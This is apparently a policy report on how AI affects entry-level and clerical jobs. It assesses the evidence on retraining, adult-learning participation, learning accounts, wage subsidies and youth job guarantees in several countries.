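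Manning and Aguirre found that highly exposed workers are on average better placed to adapt than others. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. But another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. In a summary for Brookings, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women.

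The table lists some of the highly exposed occupations. An adaptive capacity of 14 means the occupation scores higher than the occupations of 14% of workers.

| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.8 million | 62% | 23 |
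| Software testers | 0.2 million | 60% | 97 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.3 million | 50% | 99 |

The three clerical occupations account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. The share of workers who are vulnerable is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks, but it varies little across the country, from 3.1% to 5.2% in 90% of urban areas.

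Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity score is more useful for finding the people whom job loss would hurt most than for predicting who would benefit from retraining. Savings help people pay the rent during a longer job search, but Manning and Aguirre cite little evidence that savings lead to better-paid work. People with low scores may still retrain successfully. Office clerks were among the most common exposed workers in Hyman and colleagues' data, and trainees from exposed jobs gained on average.

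### Graduates without a first job

Neither WIOA study provides direct evidence about graduates who have never worked, because both rely on data about a person's occupation and earnings before the programme. Most of the people they cover are also very different from graduates. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 63% of trainees had low incomes, and trainees were more likely than other participants to have no more than a high-school education. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, cautiously suggests that displaced workers aim for less exposed jobs but warns against concluding that "everyone should go do a job-training program".

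Jacobs and Canedy's score improved for 65% of participants aged 20 to 24, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64. But young people's pay normally rises fast, so many of them would have improved without help. The age difference alone therefore does not make the results more encouraging for graduates.

An unemployed graduate gives up less pay to take a course than someone who could quickly return to work, but may also benefit less. A displaced clerk who trains as a medical assistant already has years of experience dealing with the public, while a graduate has mostly codified knowledge, and a classroom course adds more of it. If employers now pay less for codified knowledge, graduates may need a course that includes paid work. In Jacobs and Canedy's matched comparison, registered apprenticeships raised the score by 0.038, but this estimate is based on fewer than 1,500 matched pairs, and many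 apprentices already had a job when they joined the programme.

Manning and Aguirre's results could falsely reassure young people. Financial analysts score 99 partly because the typical analyst has savings, but a 23-year-old who can't get a first job as an analyst may have no savings. The score also treats youth only as an advantage, though Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the evidence on young people is mixed. One study they cite found that young men who lost a job initially earned 18% less than they otherwise would have, and still earned 9% less five years later.

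### AI courses and certificates

Young people can try to become more attractive to employers by learning to use AI, instead of moving to less exposed work. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), an experiment with about 1,600 recruiters and personnel staff in the United States, Britain and Germany, candidates with AI skills were more likely to get an interview. Recruiters preferred them even when a CV merely mentioned such skills. AI skills also partly offset the disadvantage of being older or having less formal education.

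According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Certified for Success* (2026), certificates from online courses, platforms or universities increased the advantage of having AI skills, but only in some contexts. The certificates were worth less for graphic designers. Among recruiters assessing designers, 44% expressed negative views of AI skills and 49% expressed positive ones.

These recruiters were taking part in a study, so choosing a weak candidate had no consequences for them. When researchers applied for 1,185 real entry-level vacancies in Britain in 2021, however, listing AI skills on a CV made no difference overall to the chance of an interview, though it seemed to help in marketing. Employers may value AI skills more since ChatGPT's release, and repeating the experiment in 2026 would show whether they do.

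There is less evidence on pay. The blog post *Research Reveals The Career Boost When We Have AI Skills* describes British research in which men with AI qualifications got jobs paying 12% more than men without them. For women, the difference was 13%. This premium could reflect the kind of employers that want AI specialists as much as the value of the qualification. It is also a poor guide to how much a short course in writing prompts would add to a graduate's salary.

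Most employers seem to regard AI skills as useful but not decisive. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 78% called proficiency with AI tools at least somewhat important, but only 19% called it very important (Elliot, 2026, *What AI Skills Do Managers Actually Look for on a Resume?*). A certificate is therefore unlikely to make up for the three years' experience that many employers now ask for in entry-level adverts.

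Employers can also get AI skills by retraining their staff instead of hiring. *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (Athreya, 2026), by the New York Fed's research director, reports that firms adopting AI overwhelmingly plan to retrain workers rather than dismiss them. Some are hiring more people who are proficient with AI, while others are hiring fewer people because AI does some of the work. Retraining protects people who already have jobs but doesn't help graduates outside the firm, and it may reduce the firm's need to recruit them.

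Any advantage from a certificate should also shrink as more applicants get one. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, the employer interviews 20, and applicants with a certificate are twice as likely to get an interview as those without. If 10 applicants have the certificate, each of them has a 36% chance and everyone else has 18%. If 90 have it, the employer still interviews only 20 people, so their chance falls to 21% and the chance for the other 10 falls to about 11%.

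## Who takes part in adult learning, and can public money widen it?

About 40% of adults in OECD countries take part in job-related learning each year. Graduates, high earners and people in skilled jobs get the most of it. Public money can put more people on courses, but in a Swiss randomised trial the people most likely to benefit were the least likely to use the funding.

### Participation by education, age and pay

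The best international figures come from the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which asked people aged 25 to 65 about the previous 12 months. Participation ranged from 13% in South Korea to 58% in Finland and Norway, according to the OECD's *Trends in Adult Learning*. The table gives averages from the OECD's *Who is missing out?*

| Characteristic | Group that trains more | Group that trains less |
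|---|---|---|
| Age | 25–34: 51% | 55–65: 26% |
| Literacy | Highest levels: 61% | Lowest levels: 23% |
| Pay | Top quarter of earners: 58% | Bottom quarter: 34% |
| Parents' education | At least one graduate: 52% | Neither finished upper secondary school: 28% |
| Work | Employed: 43% | Neither working nor looking for work: 14% |

Unemployed people fall in between, at 36%. The widest gap is by education, with graduates 35 percentage points more likely to take part than people who did not finish upper secondary school.

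Most of this learning is brief. Of the job-related courses that don't lead to a formal qualification, 42% last a day or less and another 40% last up to a week. The most common subject is health and safety. Only 8% of adults are studying for a formal qualification, so the 40% participation rate greatly overstates how many people are preparing for a different occupation.

Participation in adult learning has fallen in many countries over the past decade, although changes to the survey questions make the size of the fall uncertain. Gaps between groups have often narrowed, mainly because graduates and high earners now train less.

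The European Union wants 60% of adults to take part in learning each year by 2030. The European Commission's *Comparative report* puts participation at 39.5% in 2022 in the survey used for the target, but at 28.5% in 2024 in another survey. A third measure, which counts only learning in the previous four weeks, was 13.7% in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026).

The four-week measure is more likely to count people who take long courses. Someone who takes a one-day course once a year has about an 8% chance of having done so in any given four weeks, compared with nearly 60% for someone who takes a six-month course. Unemployed people take longer courses when they train, which may be why their participation rate is relatively high on this measure (15% in 2024, according to iMOVE's *Explore education and training in the EU*).

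### Workers at risk of automation

In 2019 the OECD found that 40% of workers in the jobs most at risk of automation received training, compared with 59% of those in low-risk jobs (*Nations must boost adult training in face of automation*, 2019). Those risk scores predate language models, and many of the occupations now most exposed to AI employ graduates, who get a lot of training, so the 2019 gap can't simply be applied to AI.

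In 11 countries, office clerks, customer service representatives and other clerical workers take part in adult learning at rates closer to those of cleaners and kitchen assistants than to those of skilled workers. Clerical workers are highly exposed to AI, and in the United States they are also among the workers least able to cope with losing their jobs.

### Why the people who most need training get least

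In the survey, 24% of adults said something had stopped them from training, or from training more. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* reports that, as their main reason, 48% of them cited a lack of time because of work or family, 14% a lack of suitable training and 13% cost.

Out of every 100 adults, 24 met an obstacle to training. The main obstacle was lack of time for about 12 of them and cost for only about 3. More than half of the 24 had already taken a course that year and wanted another, so some of the benefit of removing obstacles would go to people who already train. Another 50 or so adults neither trained nor wanted to.

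People cite cost more often when they can give more than one reason. The EU's survey allowed this, and among those who reported obstacles, 32% of women and 25% of men mentioned cost. Women were also much more likely than men to mention family.

Adults may lack interest in training for reasons that policy can change. People who did badly at school may expect to do badly again, and a warehouse worker whose only training has been an annual safety course has little reason to expect much from another course. The OECD therefore warns against treating the uninterested half as simply unmotivated.

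Employers control access to much adult training because most of it takes place at work and during working hours. According to the Nordic Labour Journal's *New ILO report*, only 16% of people aged 15 to 64 in the ILO's surveys had structured training in the past year, while 51% of full-time permanent staff in formal firms received training from their employer.

An employer can leave lower-paid staff out of training because it gains less from training them, even if it has no prejudice against them. Suppose a $3,000 course would make either an analyst or a clerk 5% more productive. If the analyst produces work worth $100,000 a year and the clerk $40,000, the firm gains extra work worth $5,000 in the first year from training the analyst and $2,000 from training the clerk. It has even less reason to train the clerk if it expects AI to do the clerk's job soon. TUAC's *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026),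 by the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, argues that this is why workers need a negotiated right to training and paid leave.

People's jobs account for much of the gap in training between education levels. When the OECD compared people with similar ages, backgrounds, pay and occupational skill levels, the gap between graduates and the least educated shrank from 35 percentage points to 14. People in skilled occupations were still 22 points more likely to train than those in the least skilled ones. A graduate who takes a job in a shop may therefore miss out on training as well as higher pay.

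### Literacy and numeracy over the past decade

The same survey tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD (2024) found that literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark since the first round a decade earlier, and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Declines were larger and more widespread among adults with little education. Numeracy did somewhat better, with average scores rising in eight countries, according to the OECD's *Editorial*.

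Nearly one adult in three now has low literacy or numeracy skills. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) reports that this share rose significantly in 11 of the 27 countries that took part in both survey rounds and fell only in Denmark and Finland.

Low literacy makes retraining harder. Adults at Level 1, near the bottom of the literacy scale, can understand a short text but have trouble finding information in a longer one that contains distractions. They would find many vocational courses difficult, and would also struggle to check a long document drafted by an AI system.

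Literacy was more likely to fall in countries where participation in adult learning fell. The OECD does not claim that one caused the other. Four-fifths of non-formal courses last a week or less, so a modest fall in participation seems unlikely to explain much of the decline in literacy.

### Smaller pay gains from training

Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz estimate in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* that people who had recently taken a non-formal course earned 6.2% more than similar people who had not. In countries with data from both rounds, this difference shrank by 4.6 percentage points over about a decade. The extra pay that goes with more years of education fell by 2.2 points, and the extra pay for numeracy hardly changed.

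Generative AI can't explain much of this, because the second round took place in 2022 and 2023, when few workplaces used it. Employers were unusually short of staff in those years, which may have raised pay for less qualified workers. The survey had also changed its questions about non-formal training, which may account for part of the measured fall in the gain from training.

It is also unclear how much of the 6.2% comes from the training. Workers who take one-day courses earn about the same extra pay as those whose courses last more than a week. Lassébie and colleagues take this as a sign that short, flexible courses are no less valuable. But one day of teaching is unlikely to raise pay by 6%, so the similarity may mean that employers send their better-paid or more promising staff on both kinds of course. The extra pay is also larger when the employer pays for the course. This fits the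 same explanation, although employers may simply choose more useful courses.

Lassébie and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing people who trained with people who had wanted to train but were prevented by something unexpected. The difference in pay hardly changed, which is some evidence that training helps. Still, the survey includes only one interview with each person, so it cannot show whether anyone's pay rose after a course.

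Certificates from non-formal courses brought no extra pay on average. Many cover compulsory subjects such as safety, or mean little to other employers.

### The Swiss voucher trial

In January 2006 the Swiss government sent training vouchers to 2,437 randomly chosen people aged 20 to 60. *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012) compared them with people who had answered the same labour force survey but got no voucher. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 francs, and a franc was then worth roughly a US dollar. Recipients, who did not know they were in an experiment, could spend them on any course that started by July.

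Only 18.4% used the voucher, according to an earlier version of the study, *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (2011). Those who did spent an average of 42 hours on their courses. About 40% chose a course directly related to their job, 28% a foreign language, 21% IT and only 10% a leisure course.

The vouchers widened participation. Recipients were 12 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to take a course with a fee. This suggests that price matters to more people than the 3 in 100 who call it their main obstacle, although the two figures come from different countries and periods. The 12-point difference also means that perhaps a third of those who used a voucher would have taken a course with a fee anyway.

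A year later, recipients were no more likely to have a job and earned no more per hour. But the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain. It ruled out an average pay rise of more than about 1% across all recipients. Only about one in nine took a course because of the voucher, however, so a 1% average rise would mean a gain of about 9% for each of them.

The Swiss data also show how misleading ordinary comparisons can be.

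| Method | Extra pay after a self-financed course |
|---|---|
| Comparing people of the same age, sex and nationality | 6.8% |
| Also allowing for education, family, job and earlier pay | 1.5% |
| Using the random vouchers | About –1%, with a wide margin of error |

The 6.8% figure is close to the 6.2% in the OECD's survey, though the OECD adjusted for many more differences between people. Adjusting for education reduced the 6.8% substantially, and also adjusting for earlier pay and jobs reduced it further.

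Less educated people seemed to gain most from adult education but were least likely to use the voucher, so the money went disproportionately to people who needed it less. The earlier version of the study found no significant reduction in employer-funded training, but Woessmann, one of the researchers, writes in *Adult education* that the programme appeared to crowd it out.

What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evaluations of economic policy, concludes that governments should target vouchers, possibly at unemployed people, and offer larger incentives to people with low skills. The trial tested neither approach, and its courses were much shorter than those that have helped people change occupation.

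### Learning accounts in Singapore and France

An individual learning account entitles an adult to public money for approved courses. It is meant to last through a career, unlike a one-off voucher, and people keep it when they change employer. The European Commission is encouraging member states to set them up.

Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme has given citizens aged 25 and over S$500 of credit since 2016, on top of course subsidies. About 260,000 people used their credit in 2024, according to the government agency that runs the scheme. That figure does not show how many of them would have paid for a course themselves, or whether their pay rose.

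In 2024 Singapore's government added S$4,000 for each citizen aged 40 and over, which they can spend only on courses chosen for their link to jobs. Those who take selected courses full-time can also claim half their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month. This newer support suits a career change much better than the earlier S$500, which can pay for a short course but not for months without wages.

France's personal training account, the *compte personnel de formation*, is larger. Most employees build up €500 a year, to a maximum of €5,000, and people with few qualifications build up €800, to a maximum of €8,000. Since late 2019, account holders have been able to book a course through an app without asking an employer or adviser. Bookings rose quickly, to about 2.1 million courses in 2021. Driving lessons have been among the most popular purchases. They may help someone get to work but seldom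 amount to retraining.

The app also made fraud easy. Callers persuaded people to hand over their login details or sign up for worthless courses, and some training companies billed for courses that never took place. The French finance ministry's financial intelligence unit identified €43 million of suspected fraud in 2021, up from €8 million in 2020. The government tightened identity checks in 2022 and banned unsolicited selling at the end of that year. By 2023 the number of courses had fallen to about 1.3 million.

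In May 2024 France introduced a co-payment of €100 per course, which has since risen. Job seekers are exempt, as are employees whose employer contributes to the course. A flat fee discourages casual use, but it most affects people with little money and people choosing cheap courses. A €100 fee is 5% of the price of a €2,000 course and half the price of a €200 one. The large fall in use came before the co-payment, so the fee can't have caused it.

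Both countries have shown that an account can reach many people, but the number of courses taken doesn't show whether those people end up in better jobs. France's experience also suggests that this number is a poor measure of success, since the 2021 peak included courses that people had not really chosen.

### Paid study in Sweden

Sweden's transition study support addresses lack of time, the most common obstacle to adult learning. Since 2023 it has paid experienced workers 80% of their lost wages, up to a cap, for a maximum of 44 weeks of full-time study. They can also borrow money, and a long-standing law gives employees the right to take leave for study.

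This is a much larger intervention than a voucher. A 44-week course is long enough to train for some new occupations, while the average Swiss voucher recipient spent 42 hours in class. The cost per person is correspondingly high, and applicants must show that the course will strengthen their position in the labour market.

From the start, the student finance agency got far more applications than it could process quickly, and some people didn't get a decision until after their course had begun. The first students started less than four years ago, so it is too early to know whether they will earn more in the long run.

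The scheme is open only to people aged 27 or over who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years. It helps an experienced clerk whose job is changing but excludes nearly everyone at the start of a career.

### England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement

England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement will fund new courses and modules that start on or after 1 January 2027, according to the government's guidance *Student finance*. The first courses were originally due to start in September 2025. Chowen (2024) reported in *Budget 2024* that ministers had postponed them to January 2026 and then by another year.

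The entitlement is a loan that covers tuition fees for the equivalent of four years of study, currently up to £39,160, and people can use it until they are 60. It replaces the existing student loans and the loans for adults taking higher-level qualifications, according to Go Higher West Yorkshire's *GHWY LLE Workshop 23rd June 2026* (2026).

The main change under the Lifelong Learning Entitlement is that people will be able to borrow for a single module instead of a full academic year. A bookkeeper could study one module on data analysis while working, and perhaps take a second module two years later. Eligible students who attend in person can also get help with living costs, according to The Education Hub's *What the Lifelong Learning entitlement means for you* (2026).

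Smaller courses make it easier to fit study around a job, but a loan does less than a grant to reduce the cost. Workers have to judge whether a module will raise their pay enough to be worth the debt, and the evidence on short courses is little help. The entitlement also covers only higher education, so it does not directly help adults who first need to improve their reading or arithmetic.

### People in their twenties without an employer

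Adults aged 25 to 34 have the highest participation rate. Euronews (2025) reports an even higher figure from an earlier OECD report, over 60% at ages 25 to 29. These figures are limited evidence of how well young people are served, because they leave out everyone under 25 and include some people who are still finishing their initial education. They also include many young people trained by their employers, and graduates who cannot get a first job don't have access to that training.

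Take a 23-year-old with a three-year degree who has never had a job. The four schemes would offer this graduate very different amounts.

| Scheme | Main condition | What the graduate could get |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's SkillsFuture credit | Aged 25 or over | Nothing for two years, then S$500 |
| France's training account | Credit builds up through work | An empty account |
| Sweden's transition study support | Aged 27 or over, with eight years of work | Nothing |
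| England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement | Study entitlement left over | About a year's tuition, or £9,790, as a loan |

These countries offer other help, such as ordinary student grants and loans in Sweden and money that the French employment service can add to a job seeker's account. But the schemes designed for lifelong learning give most to people who have already worked for years. That is reasonable if the aim is to help a 45-year-old who last studied two decades ago, though it leaves out young people who finished their education just as employers began to hire fewer beginners.

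England's scheme is the most open to people in their twenties. A 23-year-old who has not been to university could still borrow for the full four years of study. Someone who has used all four years on a degree could borrow again only in some cases, such as for subjects the government treats as a priority. A graduate who borrows for another year would have more debt and still lack work experience. Lowering the minimum ages in Singapore and Sweden would not give young people work experience either, because those schemes also pay only for study.

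For young people without a job, public employment services are for now more promising than learning accounts, because they can combine a course with help finding work. In Austria and Switzerland, which emphasise training for unemployed people, the unemployed take part in learning almost as often as employees. In England, Finland, Germany and Norway, their participation rate is more than 20 percentage points lower than that of employees.

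## Which policies would keep young people in work?

Subsidised jobs and lower employer taxes have the best record of getting young people into work, though no government has tested them against a fall in hiring caused by AI. The evidence for grants for short courses is weaker, and there is hardly any evidence for taxing AI or for copying medical residencies in other professions. By December 2026 Britain had begun paying employers to take on young people, while most American proposals were still bills before Congress.

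### Making beginners cheaper to hire

Sweden ran a large test of a wage subsidy for young workers. Between 2007 and 2009 it cut employers' payroll tax on workers aged up to 26 from 31.4% of wages to 15.5%. At the same pay, this lowered the cost of employing them, wages and tax combined, by 12%. Payroll software applied the lower rate automatically, so nearly every employer got it.

*Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) compared young workers who qualified for a payroll tax cut with slightly older workers who did not. Employers did not pass the saving on specifically to the young workers as higher pay, and young people's employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) used more years of data and found that the gain had grown to 4 to 5 points by the sixth and seventh years.

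The gain in employment also outlasted the tax cut. People who had grown too old to qualify were still more likely to have a job, and youth employment stayed high for at least three years after Sweden abolished the tax cut in 2015 and 2016. One possible reason is that employers had become less prejudiced against young applicants. Fewer job adverts set a minimum age once the tax cut began, and the number did not rise again after the tax cut ended.

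In an earlier version of the first paper, Saez and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to fewer young people leaving their jobs rather than to more hiring. That matters for the United States, where young people already in exposed jobs are mostly keeping them and the shortfall is in hiring.

The main objection is deadweight: the government also gives up tax on young people who would have worked anyway. Suppose 60 of every 100 young people would have worked without the tax cut, and the cut adds four. The government gives up tax worth 16% of pay on the 60, or 9.6 salaries, to get four extra jobs. That is 2.4 salaries per extra job, before counting the tax that the four pay or any gains that last after the tax cut ends. Sweden's centre-left government abolished the cut because it thought the policy created too few jobs for its cost.

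France created jobs far more cheaply in 2009 by subsidising only new hires in low-paid jobs at firms with fewer than ten employees. The subsidy lasted about a year and cut the cost of employing a minimum-wage worker by 12%. Employment at these firms grew by about 0.8% more than it otherwise would have, according to VoxEU. Each extra job cost the government about a quarter of an average annual wage, or almost nothing after subtracting what it saved on benefits.

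Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, attribute much of this success to the credit being unexpected, temporary and narrowly targeted. Employers could not delay hiring until it began, and wages had no time to rise. In their simulations, a permanent credit creates jobs at a very high cost, especially where minimum wages are low. In an earlier version, *Do Hiring Credits Work in Recessions?* (2014), they estimated that the same budget would have created about four times as many jobs if France had paid only firms whose total employment was growing or had shrunk by less than 1%. They assumed that as many firms would still have claimed the credit.

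Neither subsidy was designed for graduate office jobs. The French credit fell to 4% of labour costs for workers paid 30% above the minimum wage, and most trainee lawyers earn more than that. A 12% saving may also be too small. It would be worth $7,200 in the earlier example, where a firm loses $45,000 a year on a junior paid $60,000 once AI does half the work.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) opened the *Youth Jobs Grant* in June 2026. It pays employers up to £3,000 for hiring someone aged 18 to 24 who has spent six months looking for work on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The employer gets £1,800 after six weeks and the rest after 18 weeks, according to the Department for Education's *Financial support to hire a young person*. The grant covers over a third of the wages for 18 weeks of full-time work at the adult minimum wage, which come to about £8,600,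 but it gives the employer no reason to keep the person longer.

In SME Web's *Businesses to receive £3,000 grants for hiring young people*, the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, called such incentives a welcome step. Its members would receive the money, even for people they would have hired anyway. The six-month condition limits that waste, but it also excludes graduates who have just started looking for work.

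Another argument for subsidising a first job is that firms try out too few novices, because what an employer learns about a novice's ability also benefits every later employer who reads the reference. The economist Amanda Pallais tested this in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014) by hiring 952 randomly chosen people on an online marketplace and publishing reviews of their work. They later got substantially more work than the applicants she had not hired, and more detailed reviews helped further.

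The experiment suggests that many beginners have the ability to work but lack proof of it. But Pallais hired people for data entry, which AI can now largely do. A good reference for that kind of work is worth much less if employers no longer pay people to do it.

### Paying employers to train

Apprenticeships address Becker's problem that firms have little reason to pay for skills a worker can take elsewhere. An apprentice accepts low pay for a fixed period in return for training and a qualification. In Germany, employers provide the workplace training and the public pays for vocational schools. BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, estimated that in 2017–18 an apprentice cost an employer about €20,900 a year and produced work worth €14,400, leaving a net cost of €6,500.

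If AI cut the value of apprentices' work by a third, the net cost would rise to €11,300. Employers might still pay it to avoid the cost of recruiting skilled staff later, but some would offer fewer places. Since 2024 Germany has guaranteed a publicly funded place outside a firm to some young people who cannot find an employer. These places give them a qualification but less experience of ordinary work.

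Subsidies can expand apprenticeships quickly. In 2020 France began paying employers €5,000 to €8,000 for each new apprentice, and the number of new contracts rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to over 800,000 in 2022. Most of the growth was among students in higher education, many of whom would probably have found work or an internship without the subsidy. France has since reduced the payments.

In Britain, apprenticeship starts among young people have fallen by 40% in a decade, according to York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Major employment drive to help unlock 200,000 new jobs and apprenticeships*. Since October 2026, smaller employers in England have been able to claim £2,000 for recruiting an apprentice aged 16 to 24. The government has also cut the minimum length of an apprenticeship to eight months (DWP, *Youth Guarantee Employer Briefing*, 2026). Shorter courses cost employers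 less but give apprentices less time to pick up tacit knowledge.

American proposals rely more on the tax system. In June 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, proposed tax credits for employers that train and hire workers, and a larger role for college partnerships (ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's Investing in American Workers Act would reward employers for training that leads to a recognised qualification, according to his office (2026).

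A credit for training alone could go entirely to existing staff, and so could the right to training and paid leave that TUAC wants unions to negotiate. That right could help a clerk whose job is changing, but a graduate would have to find a job before getting it.

### Posts modelled on medical residencies

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes training junior staff in law, consulting and similar professions the way newly qualified doctors are trained, under supervision and with gradually increasing responsibility. Their work would be meant to build skill rather than to bill hours. A junior lawyer, for example, would sit in on negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and lead small cases with a mentor, instead of spending years reviewing documents.

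Posts modelled on medical residencies target the right gap, because they give beginners tacit knowledge without relying on routine work to pay for it. But nobody has tested such posts outside medicine, which has two advantages that a consultancy lacks. American taxpayers help fund residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Doctors also need the training to get a licence, so they have a strong reason to finish, whereas a junior consultant can leave for a rival after a year.

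Brookings opposes taxpayer funding for professional training. It suggests that foundations could pay for shared curricula and that companies that automate junior jobs could pay for the training places. Governments could also place young professionals in legal aid offices or public agencies. A small trial could start there, since public employers do not lose their investment when a trainee moves to another public office.

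### Guaranteed jobs and training places

Under the European Union's 2013 Youth Guarantee, member states promised everyone under 25 a good-quality offer of work, education, an apprenticeship or a traineeship within four months of leaving education or losing a job, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). A 2020 revision extended it to people under 30. Both versions are recommendations, so a young person who gets no offer cannot rely on them in court.

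The number of young Europeans not in employment, education or training fell from 11.9 million in 2014 to 8 million in 2024, while the share of them who were not looking for work rose from 49.7% to 62.2%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Youth employment*. By those figures, the number looking for work halved, from about 6 million to 3 million, while the number not looking fell only from 5.9 million to 5 million. An economic recovery would have helped those looking for work most, even without a guarantee.

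The European Court of Auditors (2026) found that the European Commission has little information on the longer-term results of EU money for youth employment. The Commission's indicators mostly stop six months after the help ends. In Portugal, subsidised internships and hiring support had lasting benefits, but in Latvia the estimated effect of vocational training was too uncertain to tell apart from zero.

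Britain's guarantee is narrower but offers an actual job. People aged 18 to 24 who have been looking for work on Universal Credit for 18 months can get a government-funded job for six months, at 25 hours a week on the minimum wage. Cogent Skills' *Government announces youth employment drive and apprenticeship reforms* gives a target of over 90,000 places. The wait is due to fall to 12 months from April 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026).

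Two earlier British schemes that also offered temporary subsidised jobs provide unusually good evidence. Two years after starting on the Future Jobs Fund, which began in 2009, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in unsubsidised work than similar young people who had not taken part. Kickstart, which paid for 163,000 six-month placements from 2020 to 2022, had an effect of the same size, according to DWP's *Kickstart Scheme* (2024).

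| | Future Jobs Fund | Kickstart |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in unsubsidised employment after two years | 11 points | 11 points |
| Result for taxpayers | Net cost of £3,100 per participant | £0.27 back per £1 after two years, £0.49 after five |
| Result for society | Net benefit of £7,750 per participant | £1.18 back per £1 after two years, £3.15 after five |

The Future Jobs Fund cost taxpayers £3,100 per participant, and after two years there were 11 extra people in work for every 100 participants. That is about £28,000 for each extra person in work. The larger benefits went to the participants and to employers, who gained the value of the participants' work. In *The Future Jobs Fund*, Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research called these "exceptionally positive results for a labour market programme".

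Britain's National Audit Office was also concerned about Kickstart's cost. *Employment support the Kickstart Scheme* (2021) found that it cost more than twice as much per participant as the next most expensive programme at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Kickstart's five-year figures assume that the effect on employment continues beyond the two years DWP observed.

Both evaluations matched participants with similar non-participants, so some of the 11 points may reflect motivation that the records do not capture. Neither result shows how many participants took jobs that others would have got. Kickstart helped people with poor prospects most, so graduates would probably gain less than 11 points.

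Making people wait longer for a guaranteed job saves money but weakens the guarantee. Suppose 100 people start claiming, 70 find work within six months and 20 more within a year. A guarantee that starts after six months pays for 30 jobs, 20 of them for people who would have found work by the end of the year anyway. Starting after a year avoids paying for those 20 jobs but leaves the other ten people without work for a year instead of six months.

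British youth schemes have also tended not to last. A new government cancelled the Future Jobs Fund before anyone had evaluated it, and the prime minister called it one of the most ineffective jobs schemes there had been. In November 2026 an official review by the former health secretary Alan Milburn, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (DWP, 2026), called for a legal guarantee that every young person can earn or learn. The work and pensions secretary accepted this (McFadden, 2026), but the law does not exist yet. DWP's *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026) promises detailed plans in 2027, with legislation to follow.

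The United States has similar proposals. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act of 2026 would pay for temporary jobs for the long-term unemployed, according to Brown (2026), *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*. Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, argue for more places in national service programmes such as AmeriCorps, a federal scheme that assigns people to community projects. A year of service would give graduates work experience without requiring a private employer to be the first to risk hiring them. The long-run gains from the Civilian Conservation Corps in the 1930s offer some support for this idea, though its members mostly did manual work outdoors.

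### Grants for short courses

Pell Grants help Americans from low-income families pay for college. A law signed in July 2025 extended them to short vocational courses, and colleges could apply for approval from 1 July 2026, according to Federal Student Aid's *Effective Dates for Workforce Pell and Federal Pell Grant Ineligibility Provisions* (2026). These Workforce Pell grants cover courses of 150 to 599 hours that last at least eight weeks but less than 15, so Per Scholas's 15-week IT course would be too long.

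Under the Workforce Pell rules, state governors decide which occupations are in demand. At least 70% of students must finish a course, and at least 70% of those who finish must find work within 180 days. A course can therefore pass both tests when only 49 of every 100 students finish and find work in that time. From 2028, only jobs related to the course, or comparable skilled, well-paid or in-demand jobs, will count towards the employment test, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *ED Publishes Final Workforce Pell Regulations*.

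Tuition also cannot be more than the amount by which graduates' median earnings exceed 150% of the federal poverty line. If 150% of the line is $24,000 and the median graduate earns $30,000, a college can charge at most $6,000. If the median graduate earns $24,000 or less, the course gets no funding.

These rules should keep out some of the worst courses, but they do not measure what a course adds. A college can pass by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Granted AI's *Workforce Pell Grants Land in the Federal Register* reports that some commenters on the rules warned that colleges might stop enrolling people leaving prison, who often take longer to find work.

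It is too early to know how well the grants work. The American Institutes for Research warns in *Workforce Pell* that some courses may not be ready to enrol students even though the rules have taken effect. The results of sectoral training suggest that the grants will help most where employers help to design the course and the jobs pay well. The grants could do harm if governors choose jobs that are in demand now but that AI will soon do, which is a risk because approval depends on past placements.

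AI companies offer short courses too. In September 2025 OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. It would gain future customers whether or not the certificates lead to jobs, so its enrolment figures will be poor evidence that the certificates help people find work.

### Protecting income after a job loss

Wage insurance is a temporary payment to people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Under America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, displaced workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 a year would get $4,000 a year. The payments reward people for going back to work, whereas unemployment benefit stops when they do.

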